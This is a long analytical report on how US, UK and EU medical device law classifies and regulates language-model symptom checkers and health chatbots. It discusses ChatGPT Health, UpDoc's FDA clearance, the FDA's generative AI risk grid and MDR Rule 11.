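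If each reply had a hypothetical 2% chance of crossing from information into advice, independent of the other replies, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of crossing at least once. In practice, the chance per reply probably rises as the conversation goes on, because the model has more information about the user.

A company can make the model refuse requests that would bring it under device law, but the model may then refuse too much. One of the ten test elements in the FDA's paper is whether a device keeps to its scope under manipulation and in long conversations, and Innolitics notes that excessive refusal would also count as a failure. A British version B that refuses to explain why the man should go to hospital keeps its signposting exception, but an American reviewer might mark it down for refusing.

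### An unregulated chat beside a regulated function

A company can sell a cleared function and an unregulated chat in one app, because the FDA assesses each separately. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the agency may still assess how one function affects the rest of the product. If version C were a cleared device with version A's chat beside it, the man would naturally ask the chat why angina was at the top of his list. An answer would interpret the device's output, and the company could no longer call the chat a separate source of general information.

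Numan, a British digital healthcare company, offers an AI health coach called Nu, which it presents as a wellness tool. A second system, Aegis, monitors the conversations. Numan plans to add personalised explanations of blood test results, and an MHRA workshop considered when that feature would become a medical device and make the coach one too. Delegates thought Nu would come close to being a device once it used or interpreted a person's own medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

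Some companies put the conversation inside the regulated product instead. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol on the inside. The maker must then defend the chat as part of the device but does not have to prove that the chat and the device are separate.

### The AI Airlock workshop

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme in which companies and regulators work through difficult cases together. The February workshop included people from the NHS, industry, academia and patient groups, and considered only products built on language models. British law starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output. The workshop therefore looked for wording that separates medical from non-medical products, evidence that could support a stated purpose,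 and early signs that a product no longer fit that purpose. Its report records delegates' views and is not MHRA policy.

Delegates picked out words that tend to imply a medical purpose, including verbs such as "assess", "diagnose", "screen" and "reduce", and nouns such as "disorder". They agreed that single words are not enough to determine whether a product has a medical purpose. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They also found no clear rule for whether telling users they have "low iron" differs from telling them they are anaemic.

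They also argue, less convincingly, that "You have this disease" suggests a medical device but "You may have this disease" does not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. Relying on this distinction is risky for a developer, because the MHRA's page on symptom checkers treats software as a possible device if it returns a subset of matching conditions, however tentatively. The agency also notes in the workshop report that, for lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis, a concept that affects a device's risk class. And a company could easily add "may" to every answer without making the product any safer.

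The delegates had better arguments against disclaimers. They thought a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that a product's function and risk should ultimately decide its status. Deciding status that way would be a real change to British law. They wanted technical guardrails instead, and suggested limiting replies to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic output in non-clinical tools, and telling users to seek professional help when they enter something high-risk. The first two would mean blocking the question about Monday in version A. The third would let version A tell the man to go to hospital, which is what version B is for.

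Guardrails can also push people towards less safe products. A user refused by a careful health app can put the same question to a general chatbot without those limits. The delegates recognised this risk and strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether, but the report does not explain how anyone would enforce that.

The delegates' other proposals were more modest. They wanted the MHRA to write clearer guidance, with thresholds for direct and indirect diagnosis, and to consider a way for people to report products used outside their stated purpose. They said makers should check internal metrics and customer reviews for signs of unintended use, and avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. They also proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which a company explains why its product is not a device and how it keeps the product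 from becoming one. Version A's maker would have to write down how it prevents tailored answers, which might be useful, but the MHRA could not enforce the statement because the product would not be a device.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health so that answers draw on their own data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the product can help people understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. It describes the product as supporting medical care, not replacing it, and states that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." The small print in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* is even closer to the wording of the American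 statute, saying that the product is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

The first release went to a small group of users, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not eligible. OpenAI did not explain the exclusion in its announcement. Device law could be a reason, but so could data protection law.

A May 2026 Petrie-Flom Center essay by Martin and Peile argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device. They rely on the FDA's power to infer intended use from a product's design and from what its maker knows about customers. People will predictably ask about a lingering cough or a worrying mark on their skin, partly to avoid the cost of a doctor, and OpenAI knows they do. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to prevent this use, Martin and Peile argue, their absence is part of the design, so symptom-based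 diagnosis is part of the intended use.

The argument's weak point is that it treats failing to prevent a use as intending it. By that standard, the maker of almost any general tool would intend every use it had not blocked. But OpenAI's announcement contains stronger evidence of intent. The company says that more than 260 physicians helped to shape how the product responds, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and that it evaluates the model on appropriate escalation of care. Deciding how urgently someone needs a clinician is triage. A picture of the opening screen also shows a prompt asking how the user is feeling, though that might be only a greeting. The physicians' input and the evaluations probably make the product better, and they also suggest that OpenAI expects people to describe symptoms and has designed for it.

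There are good arguments against requiring FDA clearance for ChatGPT's health answers. OpenAI does not claim to diagnose, and most of the uses it advertises, such as preparing questions for an appointment, are closer to patient education. OpenAI also says that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If the FDA required clearance for each kind of answer, many of them might lose a source of information and get nothing in its place, which would harm those who cannot afford a doctor.

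The FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to use "device" for tools that fall outside the statutory definition. The Chamber has an interest in a narrow reading because its members include suppliers of foundation models, but the legal point is correct. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

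Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, the FDA does not have to act. Martin and Peile think it should have to, but the agency openly chooses not to enforce device rules for some symptom checkers, a policy called enforcement discretion, and parts of ChatGPT Health resemble those products. Explaining a person's own blood results is harder to fit under that policy. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper did not resolve this.

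The disclaimer alone would probably not protect ChatGPT Health if the FDA decided to pursue it. In the Whoop letter, the agency judged the product by its output and design despite a disclaimer, and OpenAI has published a good deal about both for ChatGPT Health. It is less certain that the FDA would win, because a blood pressure reading like Whoop's has one obvious medical meaning, while a chatbot's answers range from recipes to chest pain. The product's accuracy at triage matters more for safety than for its legal status.

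### Whether intent-based law can work for general-purpose models

Ordinary ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI does not sell it for health, yet the man can type the same message there and may well get a ranked list of causes much like version C's. General-purpose positioning has a sound legal basis, since all three definitions depend on a medical purpose, but a maker loses this protection by advertising the model for medical tasks or adapting it to them. OpenAI has slightly complicated its position, because ChatGPT suggests moving to the Health space when a user starts a health conversation. The company can evidently recognise at least some of these conversations, so it could hardly argue that it does not know when its general product is answering medical questions.

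Critics of intent-based law can argue that legal duties don't match risk. The example app's maker takes on device duties as soon as it advertises a symptom checker, while the maker of a general chatbot built on the same model has none, even though the chatbot reaches far more people. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one in 1,000 of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received advice that dangerously understated how serious their symptoms were. That would be 230,000 people a week, and no manufacturer would have a duty under device law to find out. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, describes the same gap, in which general-purpose models carry disclaimers against use for clinical decisions but the public increasingly uses them that way.

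A company that does declare a medical purpose must, under European device law, identify its product's risks in advance and reduce them, which is manageable if the product does one thing. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a specialised product keeps the underlying model's general capabilities, and that these do not fit this approach. The maker of version B has to consider what happens when someone asks the product about a child's medicine, even though the company never meant it to answer.

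The main argument for keeping the maker's intent as the test is that the alternatives are worse. If capability were the test, every good chatbot would be a medical device, and perhaps search engines too. A regulator would have to review a general model for every condition anyone might ask about, and again after each update. Makers also need to know in advance which rules apply to them, and they have more control over what they build and advertise than over what millions of users type.

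The intent test is also more flexible than its critics sometimes assume. The FDA did not rely only on Whoop's own account of its product, and the MHRA expects a product's behaviour to match its stated purpose. For products built around health, such as the example app and probably ChatGPT Health, regulators can usually find enough evidence of intent in the design and marketing. They need the will to act on that evidence and a clearer line between education and advice.

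The test works badly for a general chatbot with no health features. Its maker may have no medical purpose, so better evidence of intent would not fix the problem. Counting every foreseeable use as intended would bring these models under device law, but it would cover all of them, for every disease. The Airlock delegates suggested a light transparency duty for non-device products, which seems more proportionate but would do little for someone who has just received bad advice. The EU's AI Act takes another approach and places some duties directly on providers of general-purpose models.

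## United States: risk class and route to market

The FDA decides what a maker has to submit largely by comparing the new device with older ones. This works well for devices with many predecessors, such as blood pressure cuffs. A symptom checker built on a language model has few or none, partly because the FDA chose for years not to enforce device rules against simpler symptom checkers, so their makers had little reason to apply for clearance.

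### Classes and controls

General controls apply to every device and require the maker to register with the FDA, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product truthfully. Class I devices need only these controls. For Class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning to users. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval. Its maker must show that it is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, usually from clinical trials, rather than its resemblance to an older product.

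A new kind of device is automatically placed in Class III, even if it is nearly harmless. Through the De Novo route, the maker can ask the FDA to move it to Class I or II. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, can manage the risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification, and later makers can compare their products with this device. Apple took the ECG app on its watch through De Novo in 2018, and other watch makers have since used the shorter 510(k) route for similar apps. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in Class III and needs premarket approval.

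### How a maker looks for a predicate

A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ only if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most of them took the 510(k) route.

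A maker usually starts looking for a comparable device in the FDA's public classification database. Each type of device has a three-letter product code, which is linked to a regulation, a class and earlier clearances. The maker reads the summaries of those clearances to find a device with the same intended use. If none fits, the maker chooses between De Novo and premarket approval.

Regulation names and keywords are a poor guide when searching FDA records for symptom checkers. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, under a regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Innolitics, 2026) reports that the regulation covers calculators that work out values from empirical equations, and that the FDA has also used it for drug-dose calculators and software that supports the treatment of burns. The regulation's text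 is old and sparse, without the detailed special controls that the FDA writes into many De Novo classifications. The word "triage" can also mislead, because in the FDA's databases it often refers to radiology software that moves urgent scans up a doctor's queue, which is a different intended use from telling patients where to go for care.

### The search for a cleared symptom checker

The FDA does not seem to have classified or cleared a patient-facing symptom checker, but the evidence for this is indirect. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion more cautiously. Neither statement rules out the possibility that the FDA cleared an older question tree under an obscure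 product code, so a developer should search the FDA's database before telling the agency that its product is the first of its kind.

Some related products are moving toward the market. Aguilar (2026), in *HHS starts phasing out Claude*, reported that the start-up RecovryAI had received breakthrough designation for a chatbot used by patients recovering from joint replacement. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product. RecovryAI's chatbot also serves patients whose operation is known, whereas the example app has no information about the man except what he types.

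Companies also have a commercial reason to wait. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," and that many are therefore concentrating on tools that don't trigger device rules while they wait for the FDA to clarify what it wants.

### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, is the closest thing to a precedent. The FDA (2025) cleared it as K253281 and published its letter with a summary that the company wrote. A clinician sets up a plan for each patient in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for changing the dose. The plan also determines what happens if the patient reports very low or high readings or certain symptoms. At home, the patient types or speaks their readings,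 meals, doses taken and symptoms into the app, which provides the next dose amount.

The software behind the app consists of a Conversation Service, also called UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency's account of its review. The dose comes from the clinician's settings. The FDA also authorised a plan for later changes to the app. Every change under that plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

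For example, if a patient takes 20 units a day and the clinician's rule adds 2 units whenever the average morning reading is above target, the app will respond to a high average by suggesting 22 units, however the patient phrases the report. By default, the app also limits each change to 20%, so the next dose must stay between 16 and 24 units unless the clinician has chosen a different limit.

UpDoc's handling of symptoms is the most relevant point of comparison with the example app. The company states that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms." UpDoc records whether a symptom is present. If the clinician's plan covers that symptom, the app follows the plan, which may call for changing the dose, or for locking the app and telling the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks and tells the patient to get help.

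The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system that, like UpDoc, calculates the next dose for adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's prescription. Patients enter their data into d-Nav with a keypad. The FDA accepted that the two products had the same intended use and placed UpDoc in Class II under product code NDC, for drug-dose calculators. It treated UpDoc's chat, voice and symptom locks as differences in technology that testing could address.

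UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. It submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and human-factors studies, which tested whether patients and clinicians could use the product without making dangerous mistakes. Innolitics traces the product to a 2021–2022 randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin, but the FDA's review summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". This evidence seems light for software that adjusts insulin, though a clinician sets the rule and d-Nav already did much the same calculation.

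The conversation is less certain than the calculation. Innolitics argues that the language model has no opportunity to invent a dose in such a design, so the main danger is that it passes on the wrong facts. If a patient says "sixty-two" and the app records 162, the calculator would receive a high blood sugar reading instead of a dangerously low one, and might keep or raise the dose when the patient needs sugar. The published documents give no error rate for this step.

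### Conflicting dates, and a disputed language model

The FDA cleared the UpDoc app on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application on 29 September, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, and some law firms' articles about the announcement, including McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), give only the June date. Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* (2026) calls the decision an "approval", a term the FDA keeps for Class III devices.

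On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one that was not yet in the public database. By August, Innolitics was treating the December clearance, K253281, as the one announced. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* does the same, so the clearance should be dated to December 2025.

The sources disagree more seriously about what the FDA cleared. UpDoc describes its product as the first software device with patient-facing large language models. But the FDA's letter and review summary never mention a language model, and the department's spokesperson said nine months after the clearance that no generative AI device had been authorised. UpDoc probably does use language models. Innolitics notes that the company reportedly used several in 2024, including GPT-4.

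The FDA may see UpDoc as a dose calculator and the conversation as just another way to enter data, in which case both statements could be true. The agency has not explained this publicly. Either way, a developer can't cite UpDoc as proof that the FDA has accepted a language model's medical judgement.

### Why the design does not carry over to open-ended triage

If the man with the tight chest reported his symptoms to UpDoc as a patient, the app would presumably lock and tell him to seek medical attention, unless his clinician had planned for those symptoms. Version B tells him something close to this. UpDoc can respond this way to every unplanned symptom because it is an insulin app, and symptoms are a side issue. A symptom checker that sent everyone with an unplanned symptom to a doctor would avoid under-triage but be almost useless.

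UpDoc also starts with much more information, because its patients have a diagnosis and a clinician who has decided in advance what should happen. The example app's users have neither, so the app has to work out what is wrong, or at least how urgent it is. Innolitics lists open-ended diagnosis, and triage without fixed escalation criteria, among the poor fits for the UpDoc route, and thinks such products may need a different product code, more clinical evidence or a De Novo request.

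The company could copy part of UpDoc's design by using a language model to extract the man's symptoms and fixed rules written by doctors to choose the place of care. That should make the FDA's review easier, but the model's job would still be harder than UpDoc's. A glucose reading is a number that the app can read back to the patient for confirmation, while the model would have to match "my chest feels a bit funny" to one of several symptoms with quite different meanings. Even a perfect copy of the design would not give the company a predicate, because d-Nav and UpDoc calculate insulin doses and version B does not.

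### The two-axis grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices contains a different way of thinking about risk. It places each device function on a grid with two axes. The first concerns how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct the user, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
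- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The second axis is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

The agency's examples show how much the second axis matters. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin or on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information in all three cases. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat likewise ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed.

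Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for risk analysis of devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The less oversight a function has, the more likely a wrong output is to cause harm. For example, if a tool is wrong for 1% of callers and a nurse catches nine in ten errors, one caller in 1,000 gets bad advice, compared with one in 100 without the nurse. The comparison is limited because the grid's first axis doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

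Version A would be non-directive information if the grid applied to it, but the FDA's paper covers only functions that are devices. Version B directs an action, and the consequences of a wrong answer are severe for this man. His case is almost identical to the FDA's chest pain example. The same app would rank much lower for someone with an itchy rash, but it has to handle both cases, so a cautious maker would plan for the chest pain case.

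Version C is harder to place on the first axis. A tentative list looks like non-directive information, but a list with a heart attack at the top directs most readers to a hospital even if it doesn't mention one. Crowell & Moring also report that the agency counts assigning a clinical diagnosis as taking action, so a version C that gave a single confident answer could rank higher. Version D directs an action, and its position on the second axis depends on the medicine and the illness. Suggesting an antacid is harmless for reflux but could delay treatment for a heart attack. Version D would move into the autonomous category if the company also let it order the medicine.

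The FDA is considering whether functions for patients should rank higher on the consequences axis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any presumption that they should, and contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but it does not justify a lower rank for version B, because the man acts on the advice before any professional sees it. The agency also counts unnecessary referrals as errors, as well as missed emergencies, so version B could not get a low rank by sending everybody to hospital.

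### What the grid leaves open

Covington notes that the FDA does not tie the grid to Classes I, II and III, or specify how much scrutiny each region would bring. A high position on the grid therefore does not make a device Class III. Insulin dosing is one of the agency's high-ranking examples, yet UpDoc, which doses insulin under a clinician's plan, is in Class II. The Chamber wants to keep the grid separate from the classes, and argues that it should guide risk management and evidence without becoming an unofficial classification system. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design their products around them instead of the actual risk.

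The grid doesn't determine what counts as a device either, and it conflicts somewhat with enforcement discretion. The FDA tolerates questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility because it considers them low-risk, yet it ranks advice about going to an emergency department for chest pain as high risk. It is hard to apply both judgements to version B. The lenient one still applies for now, but Crowell & Moring advise companies that have relied on enforcement discretion for generative AI tools to reconsider their position.

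### Likely routes for the example app

| Version | Likely route under current policy | If the FDA required a submission | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, general information | None, because it is not a device | Not applicable | High, if every reader gets the same article |
| B, place of care | None, under enforcement discretion | De Novo, probably Class II | Moderate now, low if the policy changes |
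| C, ranked conditions | Unclear; a cautious maker would prepare a De Novo request | De Novo, probably Class II | Low |
| D, treatment suggestion | De Novo, or premarket approval if special controls are not enough | The same | High that it needs review, low on the route |

The De Novo entries assume that no suitable predicate exists. If the FDA granted one company's De Novo request for a symptom checker, later companies could use a 510(k), which gives each company another reason to wait for someone else to go first. Class II is a guess, based mainly on how the agency treated UpDoc. The FDA could decide that no set of special controls can make open-ended advice about chest pain safe enough, and the product would then need premarket approval.

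Version D's only realistic route to a 510(k) is for the company to limit it to calculating doses of one medicine under a plan from the patient's own clinician. The company could then try UpDoc or d-Nav as the predicate, but the product would no longer be a symptom checker.

The nurse variant's route to market depends on the kind of calls it handles. If callers have urgent symptoms, the tool is a device, and De Novo again seems the most likely route unless the company can cite a cleared triage tool for telephone nurses as a predicate. Having a nurse between the software and the caller should make it easier to argue for Class II.

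A pilot called TEMPO may offer some companies a temporary alternative. According to MedTech Dive, participants can collect real-world data without first getting the FDA's authorisation, and one of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. It is unclear whether the agency would admit a general symptom checker.

The company can also request the FDA's view on a product's class and the requirements that apply to it, under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and can discuss its planned evidence with reviewers in a pre-submission. The answers do not bind the agency, but for versions C and D they are more useful than any outside reading of the rules. For version B, deciding whether to ask is harder, because asking would draw attention to a product that the FDA would otherwise probably leave alone.

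## European Union: risk class under the Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, a manufacturer applies the classification rules in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation to its product's intended purpose, and does not have to find an older product to compare it with. The classes are I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest). *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) points out that the manufacturer chooses the class first. If it chooses class I, nobody outside the company checks that choice before sale. If it chooses a higher class, a notified body has to accept the choice, and a national authority decides if the two disagree.

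### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 assigns class IIa to software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

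The first part covers versions B, C and D of the example app. The second part doesn't apply, because the app asks the man about his symptoms but takes no measurements. Class I is very unlikely for these versions, since almost any software with a medical purpose informs some decision about diagnosis or treatment. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical software makers, found only a few candidates for class I, such as a cardio training app that recommends workouts for prevention.

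A German court has also read the rule broadly. In June 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled in a dispute between competitors over a dermatology app, through which patients answered questions and sent photos to a dermatologist. The dermatologist made the diagnosis, but the court still placed the app in at least class IIa because the dermatologist relied on the information it supplied. Version C does much more than that app, so its maker could expect to lose the same argument. The case also means that a company with a doubtful class I product risks a challenge from competitors as well as the authorities.

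It is harder to decide how far above IIa a symptom checker belongs. If the app told the man to rest at home while he was having a heart attack, he could die. Read literally, Rule 11 therefore puts versions B, C and D in class III, however unlikely the mistake is. The Johner Institute objects that risk combines severity with probability, while Rule 11 is based only on severity. The literal reading would also leave very little software in class IIa, which is supposed to be the default, because almost any medical mistake can kill someone in an unlucky enough case.

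### The matrix in MDCG 2019-11

The Medical Device Coordination Group softened the rule in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11. It took a matrix from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that develops common approaches, and matched the matrix's cells to the European classes. One axis is how serious the patient's situation is, and the other is how much the software's information matters to the decision.

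| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A critical situation is life-threatening or needs major treatment, and is sometimes urgent. In a serious situation, the disease progresses at a moderate pace, is often curable and is not expected to be urgent. Non-serious situations include minor chronic illnesses and diseases that develop slowly and predictably.

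Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it helps with diagnosis or treatment, or if it triages patients. It merely informs clinical management if it lists options or gathers relevant information, and nobody would act on the output immediately.

The matrix moves many products from class III to a lower class, which the Johner Institute welcomes. But the institute thinks legislators should correct a mistake in a law by changing the law, not by reinterpreting it in guidance. The guidance does not bind courts, so a company that relies on the matrix to stay out of class III has a good argument, but a court could reject it.

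### Classifying version B

The first step is to choose a row, and version B belongs in the one for critical situations. The app accepts messages about chest pain, and under another provision of Annex VIII the strictest applicable rule prevails, so the company cannot call the situation non-serious just because most users will have colds, rashes and sore backs. Excluding emergencies from the intended purpose would not change this, because turning them away is itself triage, as with the American nurse variant. A separate app that handled only itchy skin could plausibly claim a lower row.

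The second step is to choose a column. The IMDRF definition of driving clinical management gives triage as an example, and software in that column is class IIb when the situation is critical.

A reasonable assessor could still insist on class III. The advice "Go to an emergency department now" leads to immediate action, which fits the matrix's description of its first column, and no professional checks the advice before the man follows it. The Group's general classification guidance, MDCG 2021-24, also puts software in class III if it analyses images to diagnose acute stroke for treatment decisions, and a heart attack is just as urgent. The assessor could also rely on the text of Rule 11 itself, which does not include the matrix.

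But the same guidance puts software that diagnoses depression from a patient's symptoms in class IIb. Undiagnosed depression can end in suicide, so the Group evidently does not assign class III to every product whose mistakes might contribute to a death. The stroke software also gives doctors a finding on which they base treatment, while version B sends people to doctors who make their own diagnosis. This second argument against class III is weaker when the app wrongly tells someone to stay at home, because that person may never see a doctor.

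Class IIb seems more likely, mainly because the definition names triage. A company should still get a notified body's opinion before it plans its clinical evidence, since a late change to class III would be expensive.

### Classifying versions C and D

Version C could fit any of the three columns. In a critical situation, the app is class IIa if its list of possible conditions only offers options for diagnosis, because that informs management. It is class IIb if the list helps someone reach a diagnosis, because that drives management. It is class III if it presents angina or a heart attack as the answer, because that is a diagnosis.

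The problem with the argument for class IIa is that information meant only to inform is not supposed to trigger immediate action, and a list with a heart attack at the top will do so for most readers. Class IIb is again the best guess. The Johner Institute complains that the guidance doesn't clearly separate helping with a diagnosis from informing about options, and version C illustrates this.

Version D's class depends on which medicine it suggests. The IMDRF counts support for the safe and effective use of medicines as driving management, so a suggestion to this man would be in IIb. An assessor could argue for III if they thought the app was in effect choosing his treatment. The Johner Institute expects most software that selects drugs or calculates doses to end up in III. But MDCG 2021-24 puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for a professional in IIa, which is hard to reconcile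 with any strict reading. A version D limited to antacids for people with a confirmed reflux diagnosis would have a decent case for IIa.

The nurse variant of version B probably stays in class IIb, because neither Rule 11 nor the matrix has a separate category for software whose output a professional checks.

### What a notified body checks

For devices in class IIa or higher, the notified body audits the maker's quality management system, which covers how the maker designs, tests and changes the product and handles complaints. It also examines the technical documentation, including the intended purpose, the reasons for the risk class, the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evaluation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years and continues to audit the maker during that time.

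The class determines how much of the documentation the notified body reads. In classes IIa and IIb, it usually assesses a sample of the maker's devices, with a larger share of them in IIb. In class III, it assesses every device. These differences matter less for the example app's maker because its only product is the sample. Moving from IIb to III changes more for this maker than moving from IIa to IIb. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, notes that class III devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

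The Johner Institute warns that leaving class I multiplies costs for small app developers and university spin-offs, which then need a certified quality system as well as a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI device that needs a notified body is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. A notified body's certificate gives access to the whole EU market and, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), to Great Britain without additional checks until June 2030.

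### Older products still in class I

Some symptom checkers on the European market are legally in class I even though Rule 11 would put them in a higher class. Before the Regulation took effect on 26 May 2021, the Medical Devices Directive placed most stand-alone software in class I, and makers declared their own compliance. To prevent shortages, the EU let many older devices stay on sale while their makers obtained new certificates. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), this transition ends on 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class.

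The later date applies to a self-declared class I product that now needs a notified body. Its maker must have met several conditions:

- It signed the declaration of conformity under the Directive before 26 May 2021.
- It had a quality management system that met the Regulation, and had applied to a notified body, by 26 May 2024.
- It signed an agreement with the notified body by 26 September 2024.
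- The product still complies with the Directive and poses no unacceptable risk.
- The maker has not significantly changed the design or the intended purpose.

The Regulation's duties on monitoring and incident reporting already apply to these products.

The last condition matters most for language models. A company with a question tree from 2019 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it met the deadlines. If it replaces the tree with a language model, it has almost certainly made a significant change and needs a certificate before selling the new version. A product first sold after May 2021 cannot use the transition. A hospital or insurer that finds a language-model symptom checker labelled class I should therefore ask the maker how it arrived at that class.

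### Language-model products with a certificate

Prof. Valmed, a German product for medical professionals, is the best-known language-model device with a European certificate. Its language model searches a database of validated medical sources and gives answers with references. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, it was the first medical language AI to reach class IIb. The company confirmed the certification and the class in a statement. The article attributes the approval to the European Union, but notified bodies issue this type of certificate.

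For Prof. Valmed, a notified body accepted that a maker can document a language model well enough for class IIb. The tool shows doctors referenced answers, so its maker could have tried to argue that it only informs them. If such a tool is in class IIb, the maker of version C will struggle to justify IIa for patients who have no medical training and no references to check.

It is a weaker precedent for the evidence a symptom checker would need. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction already knows the patient and can read the source, whereas the man with the tight chest has only the app's answer. Limiting answers to validated sources reduces the risk of invented facts, but it does not help if he forgets to mention the pain in his arm.

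It is unclear whether any notified body has certified a patient-facing symptom checker that runs on a language model. Makers sometimes advertise a certificate for an older disease model and add a chat function later, so a buyer should check which version and intended purpose the certificate covers. Eudamed, the EU's device database, is the obvious place to start.

### The Commission's new wording

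On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the Regulation, COM(2025) 1023, which it expects to save more than €3 billion a year. The proposal includes a new Rule 11. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, told a conference that the Commission wants the rule to match the IMDRF matrix more closely and to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

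Under the new text, medical software that confers a clinical benefit starts in class I. It moves up if its output is for a disease or condition in one of these circumstances:

- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or driving clinical management in a critical situation.
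- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation, driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a critical or serious one.

Readers disagree about the effect of this text. deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, a consultancy's blog post, expects the vast majority of medical software to move to class I and no longer need a notified body. COCIR thinks class I could remain empty, because every disease involves a critical, serious or non-serious situation, and even the non-serious ones fall in class IIa.

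COCIR's reading fits the wording better, but it is probably not what the Commission meant. If each of the three lines began with "to treat or diagnose", the text would reproduce the matrix almost exactly. Class I would then contain software that drives or informs the management of non-serious conditions, such as an app that helps people cope with hay fever. Alkhayat conceded that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", and invited suggestions.

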